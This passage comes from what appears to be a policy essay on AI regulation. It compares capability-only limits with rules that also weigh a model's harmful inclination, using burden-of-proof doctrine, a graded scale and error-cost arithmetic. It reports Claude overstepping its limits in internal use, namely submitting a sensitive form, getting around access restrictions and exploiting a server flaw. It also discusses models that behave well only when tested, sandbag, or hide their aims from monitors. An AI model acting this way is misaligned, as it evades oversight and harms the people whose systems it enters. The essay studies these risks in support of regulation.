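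Developers are also losing the easier option of showing that their models are too weak to do harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a capability threshold. Without that option, a developer has to argue about its model's inclination to do harm.

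### Who must prove what

Whether the rule covers a model can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the network model, like the one in the earlier example, recognized 800 of its 1,000 clean tests as tests, so its rate of harmful acts could be as high as 1.5%. If the regulator has to prove that the rate is above one in 10,000, it has no evidence and the rule doesn't apply. If the developer has to prove that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean tests, which it doesn't have, so the rule applies.

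One reason to put this burden on the developer is that it has the model, the training records and the computers to run more tests, whereas a regulator may see only what the developer discloses. Singapore's judges defended the country's drug presumptions on similar grounds, but the argument is stronger for AI because a developer that lacks evidence can collect it. Mistakes also do less harm, because a developer that fails to prove its case has to add safeguards and nobody goes to prison.

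Lord Diplock thought that a man caught with drugs knows his own purpose best, but a developer has to investigate its model's inclinations like anyone else, so the parallel with the accused is weaker here. The burden is also heaviest for small developers, who may be unable to afford 30,000 varied tests of a harmless model. A public body such as UK AISI could reduce that unfairness by running some of the tests.

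### A graded scale

An AI rule could vary the burden of proof by capability, as weapons law varies it by object. The scale below is based on the distinction between things made for harm, adapted for harm, and merely intended for harm.

| Capability | Example | Counterpart | What must be proved | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Drafting letters | Cushion | Nothing | No special rule |
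| Dual-use | Finding flaws in software at its owner's request | Hammer | Regulator shows a harmful inclination | Developer must correct the tendency or contain it |
| Specialized and dangerous | Breaking into well-protected networks without guidance | Knuckleduster | Developer shows that a harmful inclination is absent | Safeguards until it does |
| Extreme | Designing a pathogen that could start a pandemic | Machine gun | Only the capability | Limit whatever the inclination, unless the government authorizes an exception |

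The first row departs from criminal law, which treats almost any object as an offensive weapon if its carrier intends to injure someone with it. A model with bad tendencies and only ordinary abilities can still annoy or mislead people, but consumer law and ordinary product testing can deal with that.

A larger difficulty is that a general model is not designed for one specific use, as a hammer or a knuckleduster is. A court can tell from a knuckleduster's shape that it is for hitting people, but a model trained on a great deal of text and code may become good at hacking even though its developers were not aiming for that. The scale therefore has to sort capabilities by how much harm they make possible, and one model can occupy several rows, since it might be ordinary at chemistry and extreme at hacking.

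One advantage of sorting by capability is that a developer can sometimes move a model down the scale by removing the capability. Anthropic has studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a language model, which developers can switch on or off. A bank's customer service assistant could then run without the hacking module, while vetted security staff used the full model. The boundaries between levels would also move over time. Google, for example, sees the potential for automated defenses as a reason not to require more expensive security for models that help with cyberattacks.

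### A capability threshold as a presumption

A limit based on capability alone treats every capable model as though it were harmfully inclined, like a presumption that the developer cannot rebut. Lawmakers already use a rebuttable presumption for AI, though it concerns risk in general. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations present systemic risk. Officials can check this proxy without testing the model, and a developer may argue that its model is an exception.

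If a capability threshold were a presumption about the model's own inclination, it would usually fail the test in *Leary*, which requires the presumed fact to be more likely than not. If one capable model in 100 is harmfully inclined, the presumption is wrong 99 times in 100. A presumption of misuse is far more reasonable, because among millions of users someone will nearly always misuse the model. Even then, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* objects that thresholds leave open who may obtain the capability. Checking users before giving them access to dangerous capabilities would bring evidence of purpose back into the rule and avoid restricting honest users.

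A presumption is also easier to defend when the presumed fact is almost impossible to prove, as sanity was in *Chaulk*. Harmful inclination is similarly hard to prove in a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. But the main justification for presuming an inclination that most models lack is that a safeguard, unlike the conviction at issue in *Leary*, does not send anyone to prison. A safeguard only needs to prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden it imposes, and that depends on how often each kind of rule goes wrong.

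### What each kind of error costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 models have a dangerous capability and 100 of them (1%) also have a harmful inclination. A capability test flags 95% of capable models, harmful or not. An inclination test flags 60% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the two tests err independently, a rule that requires both flags catches 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the harmful models and restricts 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of the harmless ones.

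| | Capability test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful models caught, of 100 | 95 | 57 |
| Harmful models missed, of 100 | 5 | 43 |
| Harmless models restricted, of 9,900 | 9,405 | 470 |

Requiring both tests spares nearly 9,000 harmless models but lets 38 more harmful ones through. To compare the rules, let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful model, *F* the cost of restricting a harmless one, and *h* the share of capable models that are harmful. The average cost per model is

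capability alone: 0.05*hM* + 0.95(1 − *h*)*F*

both tests: 0.43*hM* + 0.0475(1 − *h*)*F*

Requiring both is cheaper when its extra misses cost less than the false alarms it avoids:

0.38*hM* < 0.9025(1 − *h*)*F*

Dividing both sides by 0.38*hF* gives

*M*/*F* < 2.375 × (1 − *h*)/*h*

With *h* at 1%, the right-hand side is 2.375 × 99, or about 235. The two-element rule is therefore better only when a miss costs less than about 235 times as much as a false alarm. If restricting a harmless model costs its developer and users $2 million, the rules break even when a miss costs about $470 million. The theft of one company's customer records would usually cost less than that, but an attack that shut down a national power grid could cost far more.

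The two-element rule catches 57 harmful models but raises 470 false alarms, so having no rule is better if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between eight and 235 times as bad, requiring both elements is the best of the three choices.

The accuracy of the capability test drops out of the comparison, because both rules rely on it. If the inclination test catches a share *s* of harmful models and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the break-even ratio is

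(1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *h*)/*h*

A regulator choosing between the rules therefore needs to know how good the inclination test is and how common harmful models are. In the table, the rate of wrong flags stays at 5% and the other two figures vary.

| Share of capable models that are harmful | Test catches 20% | Test catches 60% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,186 | 2,373 | 9,491 |
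| 1% | 118 | 235 | 941 |
| 10% | 11 | 21 | 86 |

Nobody knows which row is right. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. If that is correct, future models belong in lower rows of the table, where the case for requiring both elements is weaker. The columns could also shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that relies on reading what a model writes would then catch fewer harmful models.

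The assumption that the two tests make independent mistakes matters less, because the ratio of 235 would stay between about 223 and 269 however their errors overlapped. The arithmetic holds only if restricting a harmful model prevents all of its harm, and if both the harm and the burden of safeguards can be measured. For a pandemic that could kill millions, no plausible burden from safeguards comes near 1/235 of the harm, so the last row of the scale leaves inclination out.

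### When the inclination changes

A person's purpose changes when he changes his mind, but a model's inclination can change when somebody trains it for an unrelated reason, possibly without noticing the change. Developers routinely fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured how the others changed. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Fine-tuning the models to be more cooperative, for example, had the unwelcome side effects of making them more willing to comply with harmful requests and more inclined to punish.

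The side effects were hard to predict. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast them, its forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with what happened, where 1 is perfect agreement. Running the same training on other models predicted the effects better, with a correlation of 0.71. The models were small by current standards and the researchers ran each combination once, so the particular side effects may not recur in larger systems. The practical lesson is to test a model again after training it.

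Ordinary users create the same problem on public platforms. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and compared their answers to 1,523 safety prompts with those of the original models. Fine-tuning had changed safety behavior as a side effect, and the changes differed between kinds of harmful request and between families of models. So testing only the original model does not establish that its variants are safe. Because testing every variant is expensive, Yoshida and colleagues trained an add-on that gets a model to describe how its own behavior has changed. Those descriptions could serve as a first check, but a regulator should verify them against other evidence.

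There is evidence that the problem is avoidable. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two. Stopping the training early avoided the effect completely in five of the seven cases where it appeared, and the models kept at least 90% of the skill they were learning. This is reassuring about careful developers, but not about someone who wants a harmful model and so has no reason to stop early. The largest systems may also be the most vulnerable, since both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

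A model's good inclination may not last if its weights are stolen or published. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that every argument from good alignment assumes that nobody will modify the model and that its weights are safe from theft. Google warns that releasing or altering the weights may let people remove the model's safeguards. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the specialized row of the scale should therefore count only capability. A developer that wants credit for a good inclination would have to keep control of the model.

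Inclination can also vary across settings when nobody alters the model. Lindsey writes in an update from Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. But Anthropic found in May 2026 that documents about Claude's principles and stories of AIs behaving admirably improved its conduct in tests that looked nothing like them, while demonstrations of good behavior alone were often not enough. A regulator would still need results from the setting where people will use the model.

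Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of what planned tests can miss. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The cases had minimal effects, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity exercises. However, Claude had these tendencies before anyone had written a test for them.

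A two-element rule can allow for some of this by limiting each finding to one version of a model in one kind of setting and by making the finding expire. Existing procedures do this only in part. After a model's release, Google repeats its full capability assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the earlier judgment. Training that changed only the model's inclination would not trigger that assessment, although Google periodically reassesses the misalignment risk of models that have reached its stealth level. A rule that gave credit for good inclinations would need to require a new test after any substantial training and whenever the model gained new tools or a new kind of user.

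### Many copies and little time

A person with a knife can be in only one place at a time, but a model may run in thousands of copies with the same tendencies, so even a rare lapse can happen many times a day. Because the copies share their tendencies, engineers who find a fault in one can also correct it in all of them.

When a model is widely used, failing to catch a harmful one causes more harm, but restricting a harmless one deprives more people of it, so scale alone does not favor either rule. The comparison changes because copies can act together. If one copy exploits a flaw in a hospital's network, the damage is limited to that hospital, but if a thousand copies exploit it across many hospitals on the same night, the result is a national emergency. Copies may also behave differently in groups. A 2026 study published by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents were more effective than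 individual agents but less well aligned, so testing one copy by itself can give too favorable a result.

Possession offenses also depend on police having time to intervene. If a man decides on Wednesday to attack his neighbor but does not set out until Friday, police can use the days between. A model could go from its first suspicious step to a completed attack in minutes, and working out why it acted takes much longer. Anthropic, for example, reported three of its cybersecurity incidents on 30 July 2026 and published its assessment of the models' alignment on 9 September.

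The speed of potential harm is therefore a reason to move a capability up the scale, and Google already treats it as one. Its framework advises against costly security measures for large-scale manipulation partly because that harm develops more slowly. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security, even though this could slow innovation, because a thief might use the model to reach far greater capabilities quickly. Where harm would be fast, developers also need automatic controls that block a dangerous action before anyone decides what caused it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on a failure of operational security. In three of them, a properly sealed test environment would have kept the models off the internet, whatever they were inclined to do.

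### The case for capability-only limits

All these difficulties support a simpler rule that limits capability and ignores inclination. The limit still applies if a model is stolen or retrained, and it covers harmful users as well as harmful models. It also does not depend on good behavior during tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the main argument for this rule, which is that developers have a solid safety case if a model is unable to cause harm, even if it is misaligned, whereas a capable and misaligned model might hide its aims during testing so that they will deploy it.

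The main reply is that capability limits burden harmless models, 9,405 out of 9,900 in the worked example. Such limits can hinder people like hospital staff who are trying to find vulnerabilities in their own network before an attacker does. Attackers may turn to a weaker model with no restrictions, so a limit that applies only to careful developers can leave defenders worse off.

Capability limits also have testing problems. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, and Google acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. Regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold low, but they then restrict even more models that are harmless. A fixed threshold that stays in place until ordinary products exceed it has the same fault as the Canadian presumption in *Oakes*, which treated a trivial amount of a drug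 like a suitcase full of it.

A capability-only limit also gives developers no regulatory reason to improve a model's conduct. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one spends a year reducing its model's tendency to evade monitoring. If both still face the same restrictions, the first company has gained nothing from the regulator, while its competitor has had that year to work on other things.

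A regulator can keep that incentive without letting good test results exempt a model from every requirement. It could require secure weights and automatic blocking for every model above the threshold, and use evidence of inclination to decide how much more monitoring a model needs and how widely the developer may release it. A wrong finding about inclination would then remove only one layer of protection. For the extreme capabilities, where a single miss could do more harm than any number of false alarms, the limit would stay the same however well the model behaved.
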